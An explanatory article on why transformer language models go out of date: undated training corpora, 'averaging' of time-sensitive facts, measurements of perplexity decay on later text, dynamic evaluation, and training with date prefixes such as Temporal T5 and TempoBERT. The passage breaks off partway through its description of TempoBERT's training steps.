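# Why Transformer Language Models Handle Time Poorly: Training Snapshots, Temporal Drift and the Attempted Remedies

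## How training on a snapshot removes the date from text

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text collected up to some date. People then use them for months or years, and some answers that used to be right become wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters in 18 countries, includes an example from late May 2025, when staff at European broadcasters asked several assistants who the pope was. Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis. Copilot also gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. In the same study, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, according to DW, the German broadcaster that asked the question.

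These were finished products with web access, and some of the answers cited web pages. Outdated pages, or misreadings of current ones, may explain some of the errors, so the pope example doesn't cleanly test what a model remembers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a later report by the British fact-checking charity, also describes chatbots presenting outdated information as current. It covers ten weeks of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day.

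Language models' trouble with time starts in training, though web search can hide it or add errors of its own. Standard training discards each document's date, so a model has only indirect evidence of when a statement was true. Since 2021 researchers have measured how quickly models become outdated and looked for traces of dates inside them. They have also tried remedies, such as putting the year before each training document and training models on text in date order.

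### What a model learns to predict

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns to guess each token from the ones before it. (Some older models fill in blanked-out words instead, which changes nothing in what follows.) At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the average loss smaller. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N:

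L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = e^L

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. Lower loss and perplexity are better, and a model that always gave probability 1 to the right token would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training and uses a very large corpus. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a short stage on examples of the behaviour they want, such as answering questions politely. Most of a model's information about the world comes from pretraining.

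The main operation in a transformer is self-attention, which *Temporal Attention for Language Models* (Rosin and Radinsky, 2022) describes in its standard form. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values as the token's new representation. This sum doesn't depend on word order, except that a token may draw only on earlier tokens, so designers add a position encoding, which marks a token as the third or the five-hundredth in its text.

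A position encoding marks a token's place in a text, but not when the text was written. The five-hundredth token gets the same encoding in an article from 1998 as in one from 2024. Position is also a poor guide to the order of events in a story. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found only a weak correlation between the order of sentences in raw text and the order in which the events happened.

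The words themselves carry some calendar information. Writers put "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after a future year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year appears with each tense in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models, and found that the tenses the models predicted closely followed the counts. Such clues roughly indicate when the training text as a whole ends, but they are much less useful for dating a particular page.

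### From web pages to a training corpus

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that fetches web pages and publishes them in large batches, called dumps. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of three widely used corpora turned these dumps into training text.

C4 is the simplest case, drawn from a single dump from April 2019. Discarding pages with obscene words, boilerplate or code, and removing repeated three-sentence passages, left about 750 gigabytes. The Pile, at around 800 gigabytes, combines 22 smaller collections. One consists of 22 random chunks out of 3,679 from the dumps of 2013 to 2020, and another is a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, included three times. RefinedWeb draws on dumps from 2008 to February 2023. It excludes Wikipedia's own site because its makers assumed users would add it separately, but Cheng and colleagues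 still found Wikipedia text in it that other sites had copied.

Deduplication removes matching copies, but near-duplicates can survive it. Two versions of a Wikipedia article from different years, for example, may both remain because a paragraph or a name has changed. A corpus can therefore contain several versions of the same article with nothing to show which is the most recent.

Developers then shuffle the documents so that each batch the model trains on is a fair sample of the whole, because a model that trains on one kind of text for a long time tends to lose what it learned from earlier kinds. But shuffling also puts a page from 2014 about a minister beside a page from 2022 about the minister's successor, and the model receives both as plain text. Rosin and Radinsky point out that web text commonly comes with time information and that most language models ignore it. *TiMoE* (2025),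 a proposal for training separate parts of a model on separate periods, likewise describes the standard practice as merging all periods indiscriminately. The corpus is a snapshot in the sense that it has a last date, but it holds many years of text, all treated as if it had no date.

### Three dates for one page

Restoring the date is difficult because a page has a date when a crawler fetched it, a date when someone wrote it, and a date or period when its claims were true. For example, a biography posted in 2012 might say that its subject served as a minister from 1998 to 2002, and a crawler might fetch it in 2023. All three dates are correct, but they are up to 25 years apart.

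The crawl date is the easiest date to get, since every dump has one, but the least informative. Cheng and colleagues found substantial amounts of old text in new dumps, one reason a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge best matches, can fall well before the cutoff its developer states. Still, the crawl date works tolerably well for some collections, such as Wikipedia, whose editors keep revising its pages, while old news stories stay as they were written. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems that favour text from the right period, treats each Wikipedia dump as describing the world when it was collected, so "last week" in a dump from 2020 refers to 2020.

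The writing date suits news better. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) took it for their news corpus from the article's web address or from a publication date in the page's code. For their test questions they needed the dates when each fact held, which they got from Wikidata, a public database whose entries can list when a fact began and ended. They define a timestamp as either the time of writing or a time when the claim held. The difference hardly matters for a news report on this week's match, but it matters a great deal for a history book, which is written long after the events it describes.

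Present-tense sentences cause the most trouble because they still look current after they are out of date. When asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. That error came from web search, but a training corpus contains many such sentences, and there the model has no publication date to check. Document dates are also often missing, or wrong after an edit, so even developers who want to keep them must accept some noise.

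### How text changes over the years

Researchers use "temporal drift" for the several kinds of difference that develop between training text and later text, and "temporal generalisation" for a model's ability to handle that later text.

The most visible changes in text over time are in its words. New words appear, and old ones take on new senses, as "Zoom" did in 2020 when it came to mean a video call. "Vaccine" also picked up new associations that year. Topics change too. Few pages discussed lockdowns in 2019, but a great many did a year later, mostly using existing words.

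Changes in facts are harder to notice. Dhingra and colleagues give the example that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers, which was true until he joined the Lakers. Facts like this, whose correct answer depends on the date, are called time-sensitive. In Wikidata's November 2020 snapshot, Dhingra and colleagues found about 482,000 facts with a start or end date after 2010, counting only those that link two entities with their own Wikipedia pages. When such a fact changes, only one name in the sentence changes, so a model's average loss over a whole article barely moves even though its answer to a question about that name is now wrong.

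The make-up of the web also changes, even when the language and the facts do not. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compared successive years of three corpora built from Common Crawl, with the earliest text dating from 2013. Topics changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. Part of this drift came from the crawler, because Common Crawl had widened its coverage that year to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, an automatic detector's estimate of AI-written text, which had been flat, rose steeply in the two corpora that run past that date. Such detectors make mistakes, but phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", became more frequent at the same time.

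Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the filters that corpus builders apply could have produced the long-term trends. The filters probably didn't, because average quality scores stayed nearly constant over the years in two of the corpora. The drift is also large. By a measure of meaning, the text of one corpus could change as much over the years as two corpora differ from each other. Developers nevertheless debate which corpus to use much more than which years to include.

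### Averaging

When training text has no dates, a model sees statements about a time-sensitive fact that were true at different times but cannot tell them apart by date. As a direct result of the training loss, it ends up with low confidence in any of them, an effect Dhingra and colleagues named averaging.

Write x for the words so far, y for the next word (here, a name) and t for the date of the document. Let P(y|x) be the share of cases in the training text in which y follows x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss on that word is

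−Σ_y P(y|x) ln Q(y|x)

and this sum is smallest when Q equals P. Training therefore pushes the model towards the plain frequencies in the corpus. Those frequencies are themselves a blend over dates:

P(y|x) = Σ_t P(t|x) P(y|x,t)

Here P(y|x,t) is the right distribution for documents of date t, and P(t|x) is the share of documents containing x that have that date. The weights in the blend depend on how much text survives from each period. The formula does not mark the latest period as the present.

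Suppose 1,000 documents contain the words "The head of the agency is" followed by a name. The name is A in the 600 earlier documents and B, the current head, in the 400 later ones. Without a date, the best prediction is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67 nats (a perplexity of about 1.96), which is nearly as high as for a fair coin toss. Given the year, the loss would be zero. When a user asks who heads the agency, the likeliest answer is A, the former head.

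Training would penalize a model for correctly favoring B over the outdated answer. A model that gave B a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.42 nats on the same documents, more than twice as much, because its loss on the 600 older ones would be very high.

Clues in the surrounding words can help, since they change P(t|x). Suppose 200 of the later documents mention a certain law, and only 30 of the earlier ones do, from when it was still a proposal. After a mention of the law, the probability of B is 200/230, or about 0.87, and the loss falls to about 0.39 nats. Such clues can help a model without dates get many time-sensitive facts right inside a long passage, but a short question offers few of them.

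Real models behave somewhat like this, but averaging does not explain all their errors. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of government, company chiefs and football coaches, and tested four open models on them, none fine-tuned for chat. When the question had no date, the models gave the outdated name a higher probability than the newer one in 53 to 54% of cases. The clearest sign of averaging is a model that prefers the old name by default and switches to the new one when the question includes a date. Among the changes where a model could produce the newer name with reasonable probability, 4 to 10% showed that pattern, depending on the model. In the other cases where a model preferred the outdated name, adding a date did not clearly make it switch, perhaps because the newer name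 was rare in the training text or came too late to be in it.

Adding more text does not remove the averaging if the new text has the same mix of A and B. With 6,000 documents for A and 4,000 for B, the best prediction is still 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is still 0.67 nats. The extra text only makes the model's estimate of those proportions more exact. A larger model gets closer to the same best prediction.

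A change in the mix of documents does help, but slowly. If the agency gets 100 such documents a year, and A served for six years and B has served for four, B needs two more years to match A's total, and only a model trained on a fresh snapshot will reflect the change. On these assumptions, a newcomer has to stay in office as long as the predecessor did before becoming the default answer. The web's growth shortens the wait because recent years leave more text, while old pages that stay online and keep being crawled lengthen it. If each document had its year attached, the original 1,000 would have been enough, an idea that Dhingra and colleagues later tested.

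## 2021: Measuring how models decay on later text

Before 2021, researchers usually tested a language model on text from the same years as its training text. They held back a random part of a corpus, trained on the rest and reported the loss on the held-back part. If all the documents are independent draws from one distribution, that loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in later use. Thomas and colleagues call the random split one of the first lessons a machine-learning student learns. They recall an early handwriting-recognition competition in which the training samples came from US Census workers and the test samples from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on the workers' writing did much worse on the students'. Yann LeCun later created the MNIST dataset by mixing both groups' writing into the training and test sets. Mixing works if the people who use the system resemble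 the mixture. Mixing text from different years doesn't meet this condition, because people use the model after the last year in the corpus.

Some researchers had already worked on this problem. In 1991, Frederick Jelinek and colleagues described a language model for speech recognition that adapted during use, and others later built "streaming" models, which took in new text as it arrived. Most of these were n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. Machine-learning researchers had also studied concept drift, in which changes in a stream of data make an older model wrong. Little of this work shaped the large neural models that followed. By 2020 the training and test text both came from big web crawls covering the same years.

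### Two models and one test set

*Pitfalls of Static Language Modelling* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse language models perform on text written after their training data. Earlier evaluations had hidden this decline because their training and test texts came from overlapping periods. The team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, under the new title *Mind the Gap*.

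The researchers trained two models on equal amounts of text and scored both on the same 24,000 documents, a thousand from each month of 2018 and 2019. The time-stratified model trained on documents up to September 2017, and the researchers used documents from the last three months of 2017 for tuning. The control model's training set also included documents from 2018 and 2019, but none of the test documents. The researchers built this set by starting at the end of 2019 and working backwards until it had as much text as the time-stratified model's, so it left out some of the oldest text.

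The experiments used three collections of text. WMT is a public archive of news stories from 2007 to 2019. CustomNews, which the team compiled from English news sites, is much larger and goes back to 1969. The third is a set of abstracts from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers. All the models were Transformer-XLs, a kind of transformer that reads a text in segments and stores its results from earlier segments to look back at. Each had 287 million parameters, or weights, a moderate size in 2021 but very small now.

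Comparing a model's perplexity in January 2018 with its perplexity in December 2019 would not show how it had aged, because months differ in difficulty. A month with longer documents, for example, can have a higher perplexity for any model. The researchers instead compared the two models within each month m:

relative increase(m) = (PPL_stratified(m) − PPL_control(m)) / PPL_control(m)

Both models face the same documents, so an unusually hard month raises both perplexities and largely cancels out.

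| Collection | Training text | Share of control's text from 2018–2019 | Control perplexity | Time-stratified perplexity | Increase | Extra loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 22.65 GB | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% | 0.06 nats |
| CustomNews | 395.59 GB | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% | 0.15 nats |
| arXiv | 0.72 GB | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% | 0.08 nats |

The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities. For WMT, ln 21.11 is 3.05 and ln 22.45 is 3.11, so the time-stratified model loses about 0.06 nats per word, which means it gave the word that came next about 6% less probability on average. This average can hide larger losses on some words, because it includes every "the" and "of", which don't change from year to year. If one word in twenty accounted for the whole loss, the model would be giving each of those words about 70% less probability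 than the control did.

Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases on CustomNews and arXiv to the control's training text, more of which came from the test period because both collections had grown so fast. The three increases therefore don't show which collection's subjects change fastest. The control also trained on articles published after the ones it had to predict, which no model in use can do, so even a model updated every month would not close the whole gap.

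The relative increase also climbed month by month through 2018 and 2019 on all three collections. The researchers took the same number of control documents from each test month, so the climb doesn't come from the control having more text from late 2019 than from early 2018.

They then checked whether 2018 and 2019 were unusual years. Moving the two-year test period back a year at a time gave similar results in all five test sets. They also kept the 2018–2019 test set and trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, ending the training period six months earlier each time, back to September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between the training and test periods grew. In German, perplexity was 26.79 for the control and 30.87 for the time-stratified model, an increase of 15%.

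Later studies found similar decay in other models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA with its successor Llama-2 by how well each model's predictions compress text. The two did about equally well on Wikipedia text from October 2017 to January 2020, and each did markedly worse on text from after its own training cutoff. In 2026 Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of web text and found that the loss grew as the test text got further in time from the training year.

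### Which words and topics carry the loss

Lazaridou and colleagues split the WMT perplexity results by part of speech to see which predictions got worse. Performance decayed fastest on proper nouns, and numbers were also among the worst affected. It also decayed on common nouns, adjectives and verbs, and common nouns drove much of the overall trend because they are so frequent. Conjunctions and pronouns showed no decay.

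Many of the names belonged to people whose position had changed after the training text ended. Jair Bolsonaro won the Brazilian presidency in 2018 and took office in 2019. Mike Pompeo became US Secretary of State in 2018, and the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi that year put his name in headlines around the world. The time-stratified model also did badly on "MeToo", where public discussion had changed rather than any single fact.

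The researchers compared topics using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. The models decayed faster than average on politics and sport. New names explained only part of that, because familiar words were also appearing in new contexts. *Dynamic language understanding*, a later summary by Gribovskaya, Lazaridou and Kočiský from the same laboratory, describes the most affected words as "knowledge-intensive".

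The researchers also measured perplexity separately on what they called emerging new words, which were frequent in the test period but rare or absent in the training text. Examples are "5G" and "Novichok", the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. On WMT, the time-stratified model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with about 22 over all words.

The figure of 110 combines easy and very hard cases. When such a word appeared in a document for the first time, perplexity was about 695. On its second appearance, if the first was still within the text available to the model, perplexity fell to about 76, so the probability of the right word was about nine times higher. A transformer can copy a word from earlier in the text even if that word was rare or absent in its training data. But when the first appearance was too far back for the model to use, perplexity on the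 second was above 2,700.

Oddly, a second mention out of reach is harder to predict than a first mention, probably because the documents differ. A word falls out of reach only in a long document where the writer doesn't use it for a long stretch, so these cases are unlike the typical first mention. Still, the gap between 76 and 2,700 shows how much the model was relying on the text within reach.

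The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also goes out of date, breaking new words into more pieces. In the German test, the decay was especially large for such words. Separately, the researchers found that an outdated tokenizer did some harm, but not updating the model's weights did more.

### A larger model

In 2021 the usual way to improve a language model was to make it bigger. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a time-stratified model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than their earlier one, on WMT and on CustomNews. Its overall perplexity was 5.5% lower. But when they fitted a straight line to each model's relative increase in perplexity over the test months, the slopes did not differ significantly. By late 2019 the smaller control, which was trained on more recent text, had lower perplexity than the larger model.

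This is weak evidence about size in general. The experiment compares only two fairly similar sizes, and a difference that fails a significance test may still exist. The largest models of the time had hundreds of times as many parameters as either. Later work supports the finding, however. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, found that larger models in the same family answered more dated questions correctly but still got worse on recent years.

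### Questions with and without a passage

To test whether differences in perplexity affect what a model can do for users, Lazaridou and colleagues used a template to write 438 questions about who held a government post at a given time, such as "Who was the prime minister in Canada on 8 June 2019?" The questions covered 22 posts in 11 countries. The models had to answer from memory, a task known as closed-book question answering.

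The researchers trained eight models on WMT text ending in each year from 2012 to 2019. They fine-tuned each one on questions about 2011 to teach it the format, then asked it about 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose text ended earlier. The exception was the 2019 model, which did slightly worse than the 2018 one, and the researchers attributed this to noise in the data. The 2019 model sometimes confused the American and Russian presidents, whose names often appeared together in that year's news.

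The test is small and covers only public office, where a change makes the old answer plainly wrong. The fine-tuning on 2011 may also have pulled the models towards old answers, but all eight got the same fine-tuning, so it cannot explain why the older ones did worse. Because every question included its date, the test mostly measured whether the newer name was in the training text at all, and it is weaker evidence about averaging.

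Staleness did no harm on another task, NewsQA, in which the model answers questions about a news article it is given. In one example, the model reads about the footballer Steven Gerrard's acquittal and must say who a Liverpool court had cleared. The researchers worked out when the articles were published and took 10,000 questions from 2009. A CustomNews model trained to the end of 2008 and one trained to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

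One year is a short gap, and the test might have found a difference over five years. But the result fits what happened with emerging new words. The answer was in the passage, so the model only had to find and copy it. Outdated training matters much more when the model has to supply the fact itself.

### Updating the model as it reads

If a model gets worse because its weights stay fixed while the world changes, an obvious remedy is to keep changing the weights. Dynamic evaluation does this during testing. The model predicts a document, the researchers record the loss, and the model then trains on that document before it goes on to the next:

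θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇ℓ(Dₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights when the model reaches document Dₜ, ℓ is its loss on that document, ∇ℓ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and α sets the step size. The model predicts each piece of text before training on it, so the score is fair. Lazaridou and colleagues took several steps per document and updated the weights more than once within long ones.

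Dynamic evaluation was about a decade old. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed it for neural language models in 2010, according to Ben Krause and colleagues' *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). Krause's group applied it to Transformer-XL in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). Most earlier work used it within a document, to pick up local patterns such as a recurring name. The DeepMind team ran it over a stream of documents in date order, so that what the model learned from one month's news could help with the next month's.

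The table gives perplexity on the 2018–2019 test documents. The researchers also tried updating only the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) or only the bias terms (constants that a network adds at each layer).

| What the updates changed | Number of weights | WMT | CustomNews | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| All weights | 287 million | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
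| Bias terms only | 198,000 | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| Embeddings only | 52 million | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
| Control model, no updates | 0 | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |

Dynamic evaluation closed about a fifth of the gap to the control on the two news collections and all of it on arXiv, where the updated model overtook the control after about a week of new abstracts. Performance also decayed more slowly over the test months, significantly so on WMT and arXiv. The biggest gain came on emerging new words, where perplexity on WMT fell by 40%, from about 110 to 66, while overall perplexity fell by just over 1%. Updating only the bias terms, fewer than one weight in a thousand, did nearly as well as updating all the weights.

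The comparison slightly favors dynamic evaluation, because the control got no updates. Training on a text while reading it lowers the loss even when no time has passed since the original training. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found that one small update every 128 tokens cut the loss over a document by 5 to 8% on three current open models. The gain was under 1% on models that replace part of the attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. So some of the improvement in 2021 probably came from ordinary adaptation to a document or a type of text, especially on arXiv, where the original training text was under a gigabyte.

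Updating also made the models forget some of their older knowledge. On documents from before 2018, the updated models had worse perplexity than the models left as they were in 2017, and the gap grew gradually with the age of the documents. Later attempts to update models also had to deal with this forgetting. The size of the update step matters too. The researchers tuned it on three months of text and then used it for two years, and they left open how to choose a step that adapts quickly and stays stable when the coming text is unknown.

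Another obstacle to dynamic evaluation is the computation it requires. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) puts this at more than three times that of ordinary use, and proposes an added component that gives much of the same benefit with less computation. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) treats the changing weights as a kind of memory that lets a model take more text into account. On that view, updating a model on a document is similar to putting the document in its context, as the NewsQA test did.

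### How much of this was obvious

Lazaridou and colleagues ended their paper by asking "Is this all obvious?" They conceded that few people would deny that the world changes and that what people write about changes with it, but they complained that researchers trained and tested models as if neither changed.

It was predictable that models would do worse on later text, but not how much worse or where. On WMT, the decline after two years was small enough to miss in an overall score, and most of it was in names, topical words and numbers. Testing on random splits would have given a perplexity of 21.11 for a model whose users would have got something closer to 22.45. By late 2019, a smaller model trained on recent text had beaten a larger one trained without it. Being a year out of date made no difference when the answer was in the text the model was given.

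Another advantage of a test set that starts after the training text ends is that the model cannot have seen its documents during training. The researchers noted that the test questions in widely used datasets such as TriviaQA shared an alarming amount of material with the training sets. They asked for timestamps in both benchmarks and pretraining data to make date-based testing possible.

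## 2021–2022: Training with the date attached to the text

Lazaridou and colleagues wanted dates on documents so that researchers could test models on later text. A few months after their paper, Dhingra and colleagues at Google Research used dates in training itself. They put a date prefix, a short string such as "year: 2018", before each training sentence and each question so that the model could learn which answers belonged to which years.

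They expected three faults in models trained without dates. One was averaging, described above. Another was forgetting, which they blamed partly on web crawls containing much more recent text than old text, because people publish more every year and also update old pages. A model may never properly learn a fact that was true only during a period with little text.

The remaining fault was poor calibration about the future, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match its chance of being right. People keep asking a model questions after its training text ends. Guessing that nothing has changed is often sensible, but it depends on the fact. Alaska will almost certainly have the same capital in twenty years, but nobody can say who its governor will be. A well-calibrated model would be confident about the capital but not the governor.

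### TempLAMA

To measure these faults, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change with time. It is named after LAMA, a 2019 test of facts, such as Dante's birthplace, that does not include dates.

The dataset has 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020. They come from Wikidata facts with a start or end date after 2010, limited to cases where one subject had different answers at different times. The questions use the nine relations with the most such subjects, including a player's team, a person's employer and a club's head coach. Each relation has one template, such as "Subject plays for ___", filled with the 1,000 most frequent subjects. Each year in which an answer held is a separate question, so the right answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. If two answers held in the same year, either one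 counts.

Wikidata lacks start dates for some facts, and the researchers had to treat those facts as true from the beginning of the period, so some of the answers counted as correct are wrong.

### Three ways to train the same model

The experiments used T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling in blanked-out stretches of text. The main version has about 740 million parameters. The news came from CustomNews, which Lazaridou and colleagues had compiled, cut down to a million articles for each year from 2010 to 2020. Software split the articles into sentences and blanked out names and dates, because predicting them takes knowledge of the world.

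All the models began as a public T5 that had already trained on web text from April 2019. They then trained for 300,000 steps on news from 2010 to 2018. The date prefix was first added during this continued pretraining. The training also included one TempLAMA question for every 1,000 news sentences, to teach the models the expected form of an answer. The people and organisations in the test questions never appeared in the training questions.

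Write x for a sentence with a blank, y for the missing words, t for the year and θ for the model's weights. The three versions learned different things:

- Uniform: P(y | x; θ). One model trained on all nine years, shuffled, without dates.
- Yearly: P(y | x; θₜ). Nine models each trained on one year of news, and each question went to the model for its year. Questions about 2019 and 2020 went to the 2018 model.
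- Temporal: P(y | t ⊕ x; θ). One model trained on the same shuffled sentences as Uniform, with the year written in front of each. The sign ⊕ means joining one string to another.

An undated model learns an average of P(y|x,t) over all the dates in its corpus, as in the formula given earlier, whereas the Temporal model learns P(y|x,t) itself. The transformer itself does not have to change, because attention lets every word in the sentence draw on the date prefix as it would on any other word.

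The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on TempLAMA and on blanks in unseen news articles, and the models' perplexity on those blanks. No model had trained on news from 2019 or 2020.

| | Uniform | Yearly | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 737 million | 6.6 billion | 737 million |
| TempLAMA F1, 2010–18 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| TempLAMA F1, 2019–20 | 19.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| News F1, 2010–18 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
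| News F1, 2019–20 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| News perplexity, 2010–18 | 11.68 | 13.62 | 11.33 |
| News perplexity, 2019–20 | 14.37 | 23.30 | 13.58 |

The Temporal model beat the Uniform one on every row, by 1.5 points on TempLAMA for the training years and 2.4 points for the later ones. A T5 trained on Wikipedia instead of news, with some TempLAMA questions to learn the format, scored only 17.8 on the training years. Training on news therefore raised the score by about ten points, and including the dates of that news added one or two more.

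The Yearly models did best on news from the training years, which is full of short-lived facts, but they have nine times as many weights. They also clearly showed forgetting, as each model's scores fell steeply on years before and after its own, and more steeply on later years.

The Uniform model's mistakes look like averaging. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the Temporal model correctly answered David Cameron. The Uniform model also placed Marissa Mayer at Yahoo in 2011, a year before she left Google. In both cases it gave the name that was more prominent over the whole period. It did better than the Yearly models on long-lasting facts and worse on facts that lasted under five years, and the Temporal model fell between them.

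### Questions about years after the training text

A language model is always used after its training text ends, as in the 2019–20 test. In that test, none of the models could predict the TempLAMA facts that had changed since the training period.

The year prefix could not have helped with facts that changed in 2019. Training fits P(y|x,t) only for the years in the training text, and news from 2018 does not link a post to someone who unexpectedly got it in 2019. The Temporal model had also never seen the prefix "year: 2019". The best available guess is that 2019 resembles 2018, which is right for every fact that stayed the same, and the rise from 19.8 to 22.2 comes from those facts. The Uniform model was trained without dates, so it cannot carry forward facts from the latest year. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, it named Janet Yellen, who had left in early 2018, while the Temporal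 model named Jerome Powell.

In one apparent exception, the Temporal model placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party for 2019. The party launched publicly early that year, and the original T5 had trained on web text from April 2019, so its training data may well have mentioned the party. This overlap also makes the 2019 questions a slightly weaker test of unseen years.

Attaching the date did make the models' confidence more sensible. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for each year from 2019 to 2029. Every model became less confident for later years. The Temporal model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not, as it should.

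They also wrote 86 questions about the future whose answers had to be one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each. H is 0 when the model is certain and ln 200, or about 5.3, when it assigns all 200 cities the same probability. Some answers should change every year (the host city of the NBA All-Star Game), some every few years (the city an athlete plays in) and some never (the location of the Space Needle). The T5 trained on Wikipedia was equally confident throughout, although it was often wrong. The Uniform and Temporal models both grew less certain over time, and were least certain about the answers that change most often. For answers that change rarely or never, the Temporal model's entropy stayed nearly flat until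 2022 and then began to rise, even for landmarks. The researchers noted that the 86 hand-written questions are likely to be biased, and that entropy also depends on how many answers are plausible.

### Adding a new year

The researchers then tried to update the 2010–18 models with news from 2019. Training only on 2019 made the models forget earlier years, so the researchers took a share α of the training examples from 2019 and the rest from 2010 to 2018.

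The Uniform model learned the new year at every value of α but got worse on 2010–18. The Temporal model also learned the new year, and lost very little on the earlier ones when α was 0.6 or less. After 10,000 extra steps with α at 0.5, it matched a Temporal model trained for 300,000 steps on all ten years.

The likely reason is that the prefix separates facts from different years. When a model trained without dates learns that a club has a new coach, the new name has to replace the old one as the answer to the same question. With dates, the questions for 2018 and 2019 begin with different strings, so both answers can be right. Half of the training examples in the 10,000 steps still came from old news, though, so this method needs the old dated text as well as the new.

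### What the gains amount to

The dated model scores only one to three points higher than the undated one, even though it can give a different answer for each year and the undated model must give the same answer for all of them. The test partly explains the small gap. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 until the summer of 2018, so a model that always answers "Real Madrid" is right for all nine training years. F1 also gives partial credit for shared words, so a wrong answer such as "United" can still score. Another reason is that the models often could not answer correctly for any year. Even the largest, with 11 billion parameters, scored about 30 out of 100.

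The date prefix helped larger models more. On TempLAMA over all years, it made no real difference to the smallest T5 (20.7 without it and 20.5 with it), but it added 1.6 points to the 740-million-parameter model and 2.1 points to the 11-billion-parameter one. That makes sense, because a model that separates the years has more facts to store.

The benefit also shrank when the training news ran from 2004 to 2018 instead of 2010 to 2018. The Temporal model's lead over the Uniform model fell from 1.5 points to 1.3 on news from 2010–18, and from 1.7 to 1.4 on news from 2019–20. The researchers suggested that a longer period needs a larger model. On CronQuestions, a separate set of 410,000 date-dependent questions, the best model answered under 6% exactly right from memory. Adding the prefix raised the 11-billion-parameter model's score from 5.71% to 5.81%.

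The prefix gives the date of writing, which is only a rough guide to when a claim was true. About 3.9% of CustomNews sentences name a year between 2010 and 2018, but only 2.1% name the year the article was published. About 96% name no year, and for those the publication date is usually the best evidence available. The researchers used only whole years and did not test words such as "before" or "during".

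In the experiment, dates helped consistently but modestly, in models that are small by later standards. This fits Hossain and colleagues' later finding that clear averaging explained only some of the outdated answers in larger models.

### TempoBERT: predicting the date as well as reading it

In the Temporal T5 the date was only ever an input. Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, also trained their model to work out the date from the text. They started from BERT, a 110-million-parameter Google model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, and named the result TempoBERT. Training works like this:

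1. The vocabulary gets one new token for each period, such as a year or a decade.
2. Every training sentence begins with the token for the period when someone wrote it.
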